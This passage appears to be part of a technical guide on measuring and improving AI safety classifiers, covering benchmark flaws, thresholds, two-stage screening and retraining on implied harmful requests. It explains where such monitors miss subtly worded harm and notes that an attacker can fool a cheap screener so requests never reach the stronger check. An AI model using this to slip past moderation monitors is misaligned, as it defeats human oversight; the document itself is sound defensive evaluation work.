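The endpoint's sensitivity is thus 0.42 or 0.88 depending on the test, and neither number is its "true" sensitivity. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) independently found a result close to the lower number, with the endpoint blocking 46% of harmful medical queries and raising almost no false alarms. The paper suggests that the endpoint's training did not adequately cover well-disguised medical harm. Small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the same queries, with false-positive rates of 6.4% and 1.3%, so some classifiers could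 detect the disguised harm.

### A benchmark of 14 open classifiers

In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard was the best classifier at catching the implied requests that Gemma answered. But it ranked 13th of 14 in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, where it missed 75% of unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4 ranked 12th and missed 67%. Harsh and colleagues call such classifiers "conservative", meaning they flag too little.

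A classifier that flags so few cases should at least raise few false alarms. Harsh and colleagues do not report specificity, but it can be calculated from their confusion matrices, which give the four outcomes as percentages of all cases. For gpt-oss-safeguard, 35.9% of cases were harmless and not flagged, and 9.3% were harmless and flagged. Its specificity would be 35.9 ÷ 45.2, or about 79%.

Their tables give a different answer. Anyone who knows a classifier's sensitivity (S), its precision (P) and the prevalence in the test (π) can work out its false-positive rate:

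false-positive rate = S × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

A sensitivity of 0.249, a precision of 0.807 and a prevalence of 0.547 give a false positive rate of about 7%, which means a specificity of about 93%. The published accuracy of 55.6% fits that specificity and not the 79% implied by the confusion matrix, so the matrix is probably wrong. For Llama Guard, the matrix implies a specificity of 73% and the tables imply 89%.

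Even a specificity of 93% is low for a classifier that misses so much. If 2% of 100,000 messages were harmful, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch about 500 of the 2,000 harmful ones and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Its precision would be 7%, compared with 81% in the benchmark.

Harsh and colleagues rank the classifiers by sensitivity, which ignores false alarms. PoliteGuard, a small model that detects impolite writing, ranks ninth, ahead of ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. It caught 59% of the unsafe prompts, but its published scores imply that it flagged 54% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard ranks first with 84%, and it flagged 46% of the safe prompts when its middle label counted as unsafe.

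### Labels that the classifiers could not have matched

About 85% of the benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled these openings automatically, using scores from a toxicity detector called Perspective. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, they averaged the score for the opening with the score for the text that followed it. They labelled the opening unsafe if the highest of the seven averages was above 0.5.

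The classifiers, however, saw only the opening. Suppose an innocuous opening scores 0.2 and its continuation scores 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the benchmark labels the opening unsafe and counts a miss against any classifier that passes it. About 77% of gpt-oss-safeguard's misses were on RealToxicityPrompts, and an unknown number of them may have been correct decisions.

Humans labelled the next-largest source, BeaverTails, but Hu says they judged each prompt and reply together. Harsh and colleagues evaluated only prompts, so some of these labels may have the same flaw. On HarmBench and StrongReject, which consist of harmful requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%, and Llama Guard caught 92% and 93%. These rates are much closer to Karne's results for direct and blunt wording.

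Every safe prompt also comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the benchmark is unsuitable for predicting false alarms on a chatbot, where harmless messages are mostly questions and tasks. The safe prompts are unusually close to the boundary between safe and toxic, since 79% of them had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

Harsh and colleagues tested how much the labelling cut-off matters by moving it, which changed the definition of "unsafe" but not the classifiers' verdicts.

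| Labelling cut-off | Prompts labelled unsafe | Missed by Qwen3Guard | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 29% | 75% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 16% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 8% | 50% | 67% |

A higher cut-off removes the milder cases from the unsafe group, so sensitivity rises, as it did when Einhauser and colleagues removed the unclear blood samples. Precision falls, in Llama Guard's case from 97% at the lowest cut-off to 53% at the highest, because many prompts that it flags are now labelled safe. Qwen3Guard has the highest sensitivity at every cut-off, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing classifiers than for estimating how much harm any of them would miss.

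### "Implicit" categories that contain swearing

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of prompts in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones, which seems directly relevant to subtle harm. They suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords instead of meaning.

They do not list the categories in each group, but the averages match violence and suicide for the first, and harassment, profanity and threats for the second. Llama Guard missed 88% of the profanity, even though profanity is explicit and a classifier that searched for keywords should have caught it easily. A more likely explanation than keyword searching is that Llama Guard's policy has no category for swearing, just as OpenAI's endpoint has none for neglect.

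The two groups also come from different sources. All the suicide prompts come from BeaverTails, while the profanity and threat prompts come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, which has the least reliable labels. The 64-point gap therefore combines differences in policy, source and label quality with any difference in subtlety. Karne's ladders avoid this problem and are much better evidence on subtlety.

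EthicalEye, a small toxicity detector in the same benchmark, has almost the reverse profile, catching 92% of the profanity but only 19% of the violence. Hu likewise found that dedicated safety classifiers could miss more harm outside the areas their developers documented. In Hu's tests, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful examples, including most of those from BeaverTails, which covers many more kinds of harm than ShieldGemma's four policies.

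For classifiers that read a written policy, the score also depends on how the policy is written. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate policy for each category of harm, while Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy and published its full text. A poor score could come from the model or the policy, so a buyer who plans to write a different policy needs to test the model with that policy.

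### Image moderation

Image moderation also combines few false alarms with many misses. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used a language model to turn news captions into deliberately offensive prompts. They gave the original captions and the offensive prompts to five open image generators with the external safety filters off. Eight people rated 1,500 of the images for each kind of harm on a four-point scale from "no" to "extreme", with at least four ratings per image.

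The table shows how OpenAI's endpoint and Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, compared with those ratings.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI precision | OpenAI sensitivity | Rekognition precision | Rekognition sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| Violence | 93.4% | 68.6% | 93.7% | 63.4% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 64.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 4.3% | 100% | 6.8% |

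The endpoint flagged about 57 images for sexual content, and about 56 of those flags were correct, but roughly 184 images contained it. For self-harm, it flagged 15 images, about 14 of them correctly, out of about 94 that contained it. Specificity was about 99.9% in both cases. The endpoint's accuracy on self-harm was 94.6%, compared with 93.7% for a system that never flags anything. Rekognition's hate-speech result is the clearest example of high precision alongside many misses, since every flag was correct but it missed 93% of the hate-speech images.

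The endpoint's hate-speech figures mean very little. OpenAI's hate and harassment categories work only on text and return zero for an image sent alone. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead used the highest score from any category, so they were measuring whether hateful images also looked violent or sexual.

Mild images explain only part of the endpoint's low sensitivity to sexual content and self-harm. The main analysis counted "mild" images as harmful, although the instructions defined these as images whose connection to the harm needs interpretation. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted them as safe, sensitivity rose from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content and from 14.9% to 19.7% for self-harm. The endpoint had flagged almost none of the mild sexual images, but it also missed about 49 of the 61 images that people judged to show clear or graphic self-harm.

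The threshold may explain some of the misses. The researchers chose their own, counting an image as flagged if its score was at least 0.5. That is a reasonable starting point, because OpenAI's *upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores as calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. But the endpoint also returns its own yes-or-no flag, and OpenAI does not publish the cut-offs behind it. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the endpoint flagged although its highest score was 0.35, for violence. The endpoint's own flags might therefore have caught more than the study reports. A lower threshold could probably also have caught many more of the self-harm images, because the endpoint ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

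The labels for sexual content and self-harm look reliable, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.80. Those for hate speech and stereotypes are weaker, at 0.61 and 0.62. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, which could affect how they read symbols from elsewhere. The prompts were deliberately vulgar and explicit, and the generators had no external filter. A commercial image service that blocks such prompts would give its classifier a different and probably subtler set of images.

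### Figures to demand from a vendor

A vendor that has tested its classifier properly will already have most of these figures.

- **The four outcome counts for each kind of harm.** Percentages can conceal that a precision of 93.3% rests on 15 flags. Counts also let the buyer calculate every other measure and spot errors like the mismatched matrices above.
- **Sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the threshold that the product uses.** If the vendor tested at 0.5 but ships a different cut-off, the results describe a different product.
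- **Sensitivity at each level of explicitness.** The kinds of harm should be the same at each level, or a gap in coverage can look like a failure on subtle wording.
- **Sensitivity on requests that the buyer's generator answers.** A vendor can't know this figure in advance for every generator. It can supply the classifier's score for each test case, and the buyer can then sample the generator and calculate the rest. Hu published verdicts and confidence scores for every test item, so the request is not unreasonable.
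- **Separate false-positive rates for ordinary traffic and for look-alikes.** The fall in Verily's specificity from 0.992 to 0.859 shows how much can depend on the choice of harmless cases.
- **A list of harms that the classifier does not cover.** The vendor should set this beside the test's categories and report sensitivity with and without the uncovered ones. The buyer needs the first figure to find out what will get through, and the second to judge how well the classifier does its intended job.
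- **The exact version and any written policy used in the test.** A score from 2025 may not describe the model that OpenAI's endpoint uses now.
- **The origin of the cases and labels.** The vendor may have designed the test itself, as Verily did.
- **Results under a stricter and a looser definition of harm.** If moving the mild cases changes sensitivity from 30% to 44%, a single figure gives false confidence.
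- **Expected misses and false alarms per 100,000 messages at the buyer's own prevalence.** The buyer may have to supply a rough prevalence, and should ask for the calculation at half and double that value. At 0.5% prevalence, for example, the precision of Verily's filter on its own test messages falls from 0.716 to 0.383, while its sensitivity stays at 0.990.

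## Setting the threshold and adding a second check

A buyer who finds that a classifier misses too much subtle harm will probably try lowering its threshold first, because that is much quicker than retraining. How much this helps depends on how well the classifier's scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

### Scores as bell curves

Suppose that a classifier's scores form three bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless messages, 1.5 for subtle harmful messages and 4 for overt harmful messages. The harmless curve overlaps heavily with the subtle curve but barely with the overt one.

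To flag 1% of harmless messages, the developer has to set the threshold at 2.33. That is well below the centre of the overt curve, so the classifier catches 95% of overt harm. But the threshold is above the centre of the subtle curve, so the classifier catches only 20% of subtle harm.

| False-positive rate | Overt harm caught | Subtle harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 6% |
| 1% | 95% | 20% |
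| 5% | 99% | 44% |
| 10% | over 99% | 59% |

Two formulas give these results. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless curves, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

sensitivity = Φ( d + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) ) and AUROC = Φ( d/√2 ).

The classifier misses four-fifths of subtle harm at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its AUROC for subtle harm is a respectable 0.86.

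Real scores don't follow equal bell curves exactly, but predictions based on those curves can come close. In Karne's readings of harm inside Gemma, the implied requests that Gemma answered scored an average of 1.2 standard deviations above harmless messages. At Karne's thresholds, equal bell curves predict that 19% of these requests would be caught at a 1% false-positive rate and 55% at 10%. The actual figures were 24% and 50%. The predictions were less accurate for the implied requests that Gemma refused. At the 1% threshold, the curves predict that 83% would be caught, but the actual figure was 66%. A wider spread of scores among those requests would explain the difference.

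### Why a lower threshold cannot replace better separation

Lowering the threshold so that the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10% increases the share of subtle harm caught from 20% to 59%. But suppose a service handles a million turns, of which 200 contain subtle harm. The lower threshold catches 76 more harmful turns and adds about 90,000 false alarms, or nearly 1,200 for each extra catch.

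A better classifier could get the same improvement without more false alarms. If retraining moved the centre of the subtle curve from 1.5 to about 2.5, sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate would rise to 57%. Greater separation between the curves can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

Karne's tests of Qwen3Guard show the same thing with a real classifier. On 105 implied requests that Gemma answered, Qwen3Guard caught 24% at a 1% false-positive rate, 45% at 2%, 62% at 5% and 68% at 10%. A version that Karne retrained, using a method described in the next section, caught 89% at 1%. Llama Guard 3 gained even less from a lower threshold. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, it caught 23 at a 1% false-positive rate and 72 at 10%.

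Stricter instructions may have much the same effect as a lower threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured which requests 13 language models refused under different standing instructions. As the instructions went from vague to explicit, with a default for doubtful cases, the models refused more, but *d* hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). The average results correspond roughly to refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with vague instructions, and 80% and 5.8% with the most explicit ones.

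These refusals came from generators, and the language model that labelled the replies agreed with a human on only 69% of a small sample. Still, anyone who switches to sterner wording in the policy for a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard should check whether false alarms rise along with sensitivity.

### What a false alarm and a miss cost

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

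(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Both costs depend on what the system does with a flag. An unnecessary helpline banner takes up a little of the screen, but an unnecessary ban can make someone lose their account and their work. The cost of a miss is the harm that the action would have prevented, so it is lower for a banner, which a user can ignore, than for a block. The costs below are invented, with one unnecessary banner counted as 1.

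| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Block the reply | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Ban the account | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

A single classifier can therefore need several thresholds. A message with a 1% chance of being a coded reference to suicide justifies a banner but not a block, and certainly not a ban.

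The rule needs a probability, and a raw score isn't one. When harm is rare, even a high score can mean a low probability. The service described earlier has 200 subtle harmful turns in a million, close to the rate OpenAI forecast for disallowed mental health replies. A harmful turn there is about 11 times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly at the 1% threshold. But harmless turns are about 5,000 times as common, so the probability of harm at that score is about 0.2%.

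That is enough for the banner. The rule sets the banner's threshold even lower, at a false-positive rate of 3.4%, where the classifier catches 37% of the subtle harm. A block requires a probability above 5%, which the classifier reaches on only about 0.2% of the subtly harmful turns. If the 200 harmful turns were overt, the same 5% cutoff would block 73% of them. So weak separation limits both how much harm the classifier finds and which actions a developer can justify.

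To turn scores into probabilities, a developer can take a random sample of real traffic, have people label it, and calculate the share of harmful messages in each band of scores. The sample must be large or include extra high-scoring messages, which the developer then weights down to their true share of traffic. A benchmark in which half the messages are harmful would make the probabilities far too high.

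### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Some classifiers use labels to offer a choice of thresholds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines content as "controversial" if its harmfulness may depend on context or on the application. To create the label, the Qwen Team split its training data in two and trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and cases where the two models disagreed became "controversial". These cases count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

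In the results given earlier from Harsh and colleagues, switching from loose to strict raised recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and lowered precision from 89.12% to 68.79%. These figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%. Harsh and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile for safety, partly because F1 rose by 14 points.

That gain in F1 depends on a benchmark in which more than half of the prompts are unsafe. If 2% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would fall from 0.19 to 0.07, and each extra catch would come with about 50 extra false alarms. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the benchmark's safe prompts are unusually close to the boundary.

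The bell-curve formula gives a *d* of about 1.4 in loose mode and 1.1 in strict mode, so counting the middle label as unsafe did not improve separation. Karne's results are consistent with this. When each mode had its own threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen3Guard missed 245 of the 344 softened requests if its score was the probability of "unsafe" alone, and 290 if the score also included the probability of "controversial".

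Which mode works better depends on the benchmark, probably because benchmarks define harm differently. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it scored 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode.

The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% for English prompts uses the better of the loose and strict modes on each benchmark. Users have to choose a mode without knowing which will do better, and the average is 86.3% with loose mode throughout and 86.2% with strict. Both are slightly below the 87.0% average of PolyGuard, a rival classifier, in the same comparison.

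A production system can do something between blocking and allowing. If its classifier has a three-way output, the middle label could trigger a banner or a second check by a better classifier. Harsh and colleagues reject a three-way output because, in their view, a production system must either block or allow.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A developer who measures a 1% false-positive rate on a small sample may get 2% in use by chance. Risk control is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for this sampling error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to classifiers that follow a conversation or a reply as it unfolds.

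The developer first chooses a limit, ε, on the rate of false alarms, and collects *n* harmless examples. At each possible threshold, the classifier raises some number of false alarms, *k*, on those examples. The developer then picks the lowest threshold, meaning the one that flags the most, for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With a limit of 1% and 999 harmless examples, a threshold qualifies if it produces at most nine false alarms. With 99 examples it must produce none, and with fewer than 99 no threshold qualifies. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so one sample can still give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stronger version that keeps the error rate within the limit for, say, 95% of samples. This version needs a stricter threshold and usually more data.

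The same method can limit misses instead if we apply it to harmful examples and choose the highest threshold that meets the limit. It cannot make both error rates low if the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages poorly. With the bell curves above, guaranteeing that the classifier misses at most 10% of subtle harm would mean flagging 41% of harmless messages.

A limit on the overall miss rate can also allow a classifier to miss most subtle harm. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples are overt and 10% are subtle. On the same bell curves, a threshold that misses 10% of all harmful examples misses 73% of the subtle ones. A developer who cares about subtle harm therefore needs a separate limit for it, and enough subtle examples to check that the classifier meets that limit.

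Schirmer and colleagues tested their method on two sets of harmful conversations, and it kept false alarms within the chosen limits on both. Sensitivity was close to 100% on one set, where the classifier had been trained specially for the task, but stayed below 80% on the other, where they used Llama Guard. The conversations also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the score a monitor receives limits how well it can perform.

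The guarantee also requires that the examples come from the same source as the traffic. Otherwise the error can be much larger than the formula allows, as Karne found when applying thresholds chosen on WildChat to another set of conversations.

Developers should also decide whether the limit applies to messages or to conversations. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm if a harmless conversation triggers a flag at any point. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the classifier will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

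### A second check

A developer can add a second check instead of relying on one threshold. A classifier that takes little compute screens every turn, and a more accurate one checks the turns it flags. Suppose a service has a million turns, 200 of them harmful. The screener has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The second check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the screener's.

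The screener flags 100 of the 200 harmful turns and 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless ones. The second check runs on those 10,098 turns and also flags 90 of the harmful ones and about 200 of the harmless ones.

| | Screener alone | Second check on everything | Screener, then second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns caught | 100 | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,998 | 19,996 | 200 |
| Precision | 1% | 0.9% | 31% |
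| Turns the second check reads | none | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The combined system produces about 2% as many false alarms as the screener alone and catches 90% as many harmful turns, but this is only 45% of all harmful turns. A perfect second check would increase the number caught from 90 to 100, because the other 100 harmful turns never reach it. Raising the screener's sensitivity from 50% to 80% would increase the number caught to 144.

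A screener can therefore use a much lower threshold than a classifier that blocks messages, since each of its false alarms only gives the second check one more turn to read. If the 200 harmful turns were all subtle and the screener followed the bell curves above, the whole system would catch 37 of them with the screener's false-positive rate at 1%, and 106 with it at 10%. At the higher rate, the second check would have to read ten times as many turns, and would need a false-positive rate of 0.2% instead of 2% to keep the final number of false alarms at 200.

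Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the computing cost:

total cost = cost of the screener + f × cost of the second check,

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the screener passes on. For a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the second check, the total is 1.1% of the cost of checking everything when f is 1%, and 10.1% when f is 10%.

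In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the best screeners cut computing costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, apparently because the screener removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct flags. However, the harmful requests were mostly disguised with jailbreaks, and nobody was trying to fool the screener. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker makes the weak model confident that a request is harmless, the request will never reach the strong one. A softly worded request could get past the screener in the same way, even if its writer wasn't trying to evade detection.

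A study from another field shows how much a weak screener can miss. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a system for finding pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages. A lightweight screener halved the number of pages sent to the main model but missed about a third of the overlays. The paper recommends running the main model on everything when misses are serious.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) tests screeners that pass the most suspicious 20% of web requests to Jev, the hosted model mentioned earlier. Jev alone caught 99% of attacks of a type that was absent from the training data. The system caught 19% with a simple screener that looked for short runs of text, and 79% with a small language model as the screener. A set of rules that looked for anything unusual, and had not learned from any attacks, raised the figure to 97%. A screener trained on known harm may be worst at finding new kinds, although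 the rules also missed most attempts to get round a login.

Sometimes the better classifier is cheap enough to run on everything. *Escalate or Close* estimates that Jev would cost about $93,000 a year for ten million short web requests a day. Chat messages are often longer and would cost more, but a company should calculate the cost before accepting a screener's misses.

### What happens to the screener's scores

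In the simplest design, the system treats everything below the screener's threshold as harmless, and the second check classifies the rest. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe selects which exchanges go to the second classifier, and the system then averages the two scores, which uses more of the information. Cunningham and colleagues suggest sorting cases into definitely harmless, unsure and definitely harmful, and sending only the unsure ones to the second check.

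*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) also considers the reverse arrangement, where the second check reads only what the first classifier did not flag, and either can flag a turn. In the worked example, this would catch 190 of the 200 harmful turns but raise nearly 30,000 false alarms, and the second check would have to read 99% of the traffic. The paper corrects an earlier analysis that had combined the detections of this arrangement with the low cost of the usual one. A buyer should check that a vendor's cost and sensitivity figures describe the same system.

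OpenAI uses the usual arrangement, with small, fast classifiers selecting what its slower reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, checks. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the user is receiving a reply, and OpenAI can step in if the classifier finds something unsafe. This avoids delaying safe replies, but the user may see part of a harmful one before OpenAI steps in.

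On an internal test that required the correct answer under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. OpenAI's report does not give the sensitivity of the small classifiers, so outsiders cannot work out how much harm the whole system could catch.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The worked example multiplied the two sensitivities, 50% and 90%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The same problem arises in tuberculosis testing. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from surveys of people with confirmed disease. Of these people, 42% reported symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible in their sputum under a microscope. If the two were independent, 17% would have had both. The actual figure was 22%, because people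 with more bacteria also tend to have more symptoms.

When both tests must flag a case, this kind of correlation increases the number of true cases found. In the worked example, it could raise the number of harmful turns caught from 90 to at most 100. But false alarms can also be correlated, which lets more of them through both tests. For example, someone who has recovered from tuberculosis may have scarred lungs that show up on an X-ray and leftover bacterial DNA that triggers the follow-up test.

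A crime novelist's question about poisons could also trigger both classifiers. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless turns that the screener flagged, instead of 2%, the system would raise about 2,000 false alarms instead of 200, and its precision would fall from 31% to 4%. A developer should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on harmless messages that the screener has flagged, since a random sample of traffic would understate it.

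Correlation can also make the second check look better than it is. If both classifiers rely on blunt wording, the second may confirm 90% of the harmful turns that reach it and still be poor at finding the subtle ones that the screener discarded. Kendall and colleagues report that a blood test for inflammation detected 91% of people with a high level of tuberculosis bacteria but only 47% of those with a low level. To compare screeners fairly, a developer should run the second check on the harmful cases that each screener misses and count how many it catches, since those are the cases lost by using the screener.

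A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers automated security testing, shows that a second stage adds nothing if it always repeats the first stage's errors. It recommends that the second stage use a different company's model, another kind of evidence or a fixed rule, and describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". For a chatbot, the second check could read the whole conversation after the screener has read only the latest message. Karne's results on stacking, described earlier, suggest that using a different brand of classifier is not always enough.

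### The costs of flagging too much

When people review the flags, too many false alarms can cause serious misses. Suppose a team can review 300 flags a day and the million turns in the worked example are one day's traffic. If the screener sends its 10,098 flags straight to the team and the reviewers choose 300 at random, they will find about three harmful turns. With the second check in place, they can read all 290 remaining flags and find 90 harmful turns. Reviewers without the second check could do better by starting with the highest scores, but the subtle cases would often be near the bottom of the list.

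Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, trained a classifier to find harmful dental advice. On 420 test answers, it raised 122 false alarms and missed 28 harmful answers. They consider false alarms better than missed harm where patients' safety is at stake, but acknowledge that false alarms burden reviewers and may make the system less usable. Since 29% of all answers were false alarms, a clinic might save little time compared with having a dentist read everything.

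False alarms also affect some users more than others. When Karne loosened Qwen3Guard's threshold to allow a 10% false-positive rate on ordinary chat instead of 1%, the rate on XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 0.4% to 11.2%. Nurses, novelists, researchers and survivors of abuse are among the people most likely to write such messages, so an average over all users would understate how often they are wrongly flagged.

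Blocking can be dangerous. Someone who hints at suicidal thoughts and gets an error message may not try again, and a person asking about a safe dose may go to a worse source. In these cases C_FP is not small, so it is usually better to respond to a doubtful flag without blocking. The chatbot could ask a question, offer a helpline while continuing to talk, or leave out only the dangerous detail. These responses do much less damage than a block when the flag is wrong, so the threshold can be set lower to catch more cases of subtle harm.

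## Training a classifier to recognise implied harm

Retraining can improve how well a classifier separates subtle harm from harmless messages, which changing its threshold cannot do. But a classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from its training examples, and several obvious ways of choosing those examples cause this.

### Shortcut learning

If the harmful examples in the training data are all orders and the harmless ones are all questions, a classifier can do well by detecting question marks. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on test cases in the same style as the training data and fails on others.

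Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in WildGuard's training data. They scored each word *w* by how strongly it goes with a label *y*:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y) is how common the label is overall, and p(y | w) is how common the label is where the word appears. The top five items for "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The harmful examples tended to be instructions beginning with words like "Write" or "Create".

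The researchers tested whether classifiers use these cues by stringing words associated with harm into meaningless prompts. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew. The researchers also added up to 100 "safe" words to the end of 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard's misses rose from about 40 to 135, and WildGuard's from about five to 20. So both classifiers use keywords, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the harmful prompts.

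Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove keyword bias without retraining the classifier. They shuffled the words of a prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted part of the resulting score from the original one. With the strongest correction for "harmful" keywords, WildGuard's average sensitivity over six benchmarks fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, while its precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%. Correcting for "safe" keywords had the opposite effect. Both corrections acted much like a change of threshold, and they conclude that developers need to deal with shortcuts during training.

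Linear probes can also rely too heavily on telltale words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than chance, when researchers removed those words. The paper proposes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary, though this remedy has had only a pilot test.

### Karne's training experiment

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several sets of examples to find out which would stop it relying on blunt wording. Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and 197 for testing, keeping all versions of a request together in one group or the other. Karne trained each version of the classifier three times and reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat messages.

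The table gives the average results. The second column covers 105 held-out implied requests that Gemma answered. The third covers 2,000 harmless prompts that a language model rewrote in indirect wording, and the fourth covers XSTest's 250 safe prompts with alarming words.

| Training examples | Answered implied requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught on outside tests |
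|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench's harmless prompts | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful ladders, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful ladders and harmless ladders | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both ladders, plus OR-Bench's harmless prompts | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
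| Both ladders, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Nearly all the original requests were direct or blunt, so training on them raised sensitivity to implied requests only from 24% to 42%. It also taught the classifier to associate alarming words with harm, because the harmless examples contained hardly any such words, and the false-positive rate on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

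**Harmful ladders.** Karne then replaced each harmful request with its implied, direct and blunt versions, all labelled unsafe. Sensitivity reached 98%, but the classifier now flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because that wording had appeared in training only with the unsafe label. It flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts in their original wording, so an evaluator who checked only ordinary traffic would not have noticed the problem.

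Next, Karne rewrote 450 harmless WildChat prompts at the same three levels and used them in place of the ordinary ones. False alarms on indirect wording fell from 16.1% to 1.1%, while sensitivity fell only from 98% to 89%. Indirect wording no longer predicted the label, so the classifier had to rely on other features.

The same method worked on Llama Guard 3, though with a larger trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. Its sensitivity rose from 5% to 99% with harmful ladders alone, and to 90% with both harmful and harmless ladders. The harmless ladders cut its false alarm rate on indirect wording from 38% to 1.3%, but it still flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts.

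### Why OR-Bench's harmless prompts backfired

Adding harmless look-alikes, known as "hard negatives", to the training data can sharply reduce a classifier's sensitivity, though it is a natural fix for one that overreacts to alarming words. When Karne added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench to the original requests, sensitivity fell from 42% to 4%, well below that of the unmodified classifier.

OR-Bench's prompts approach dangerous subjects indirectly, and all the ones Karne used were labelled "safe". Nearly all the harmful training examples were direct. The classifier therefore learned that an indirect request about a dangerous subject is harmless, the opposite of what Karne wanted.

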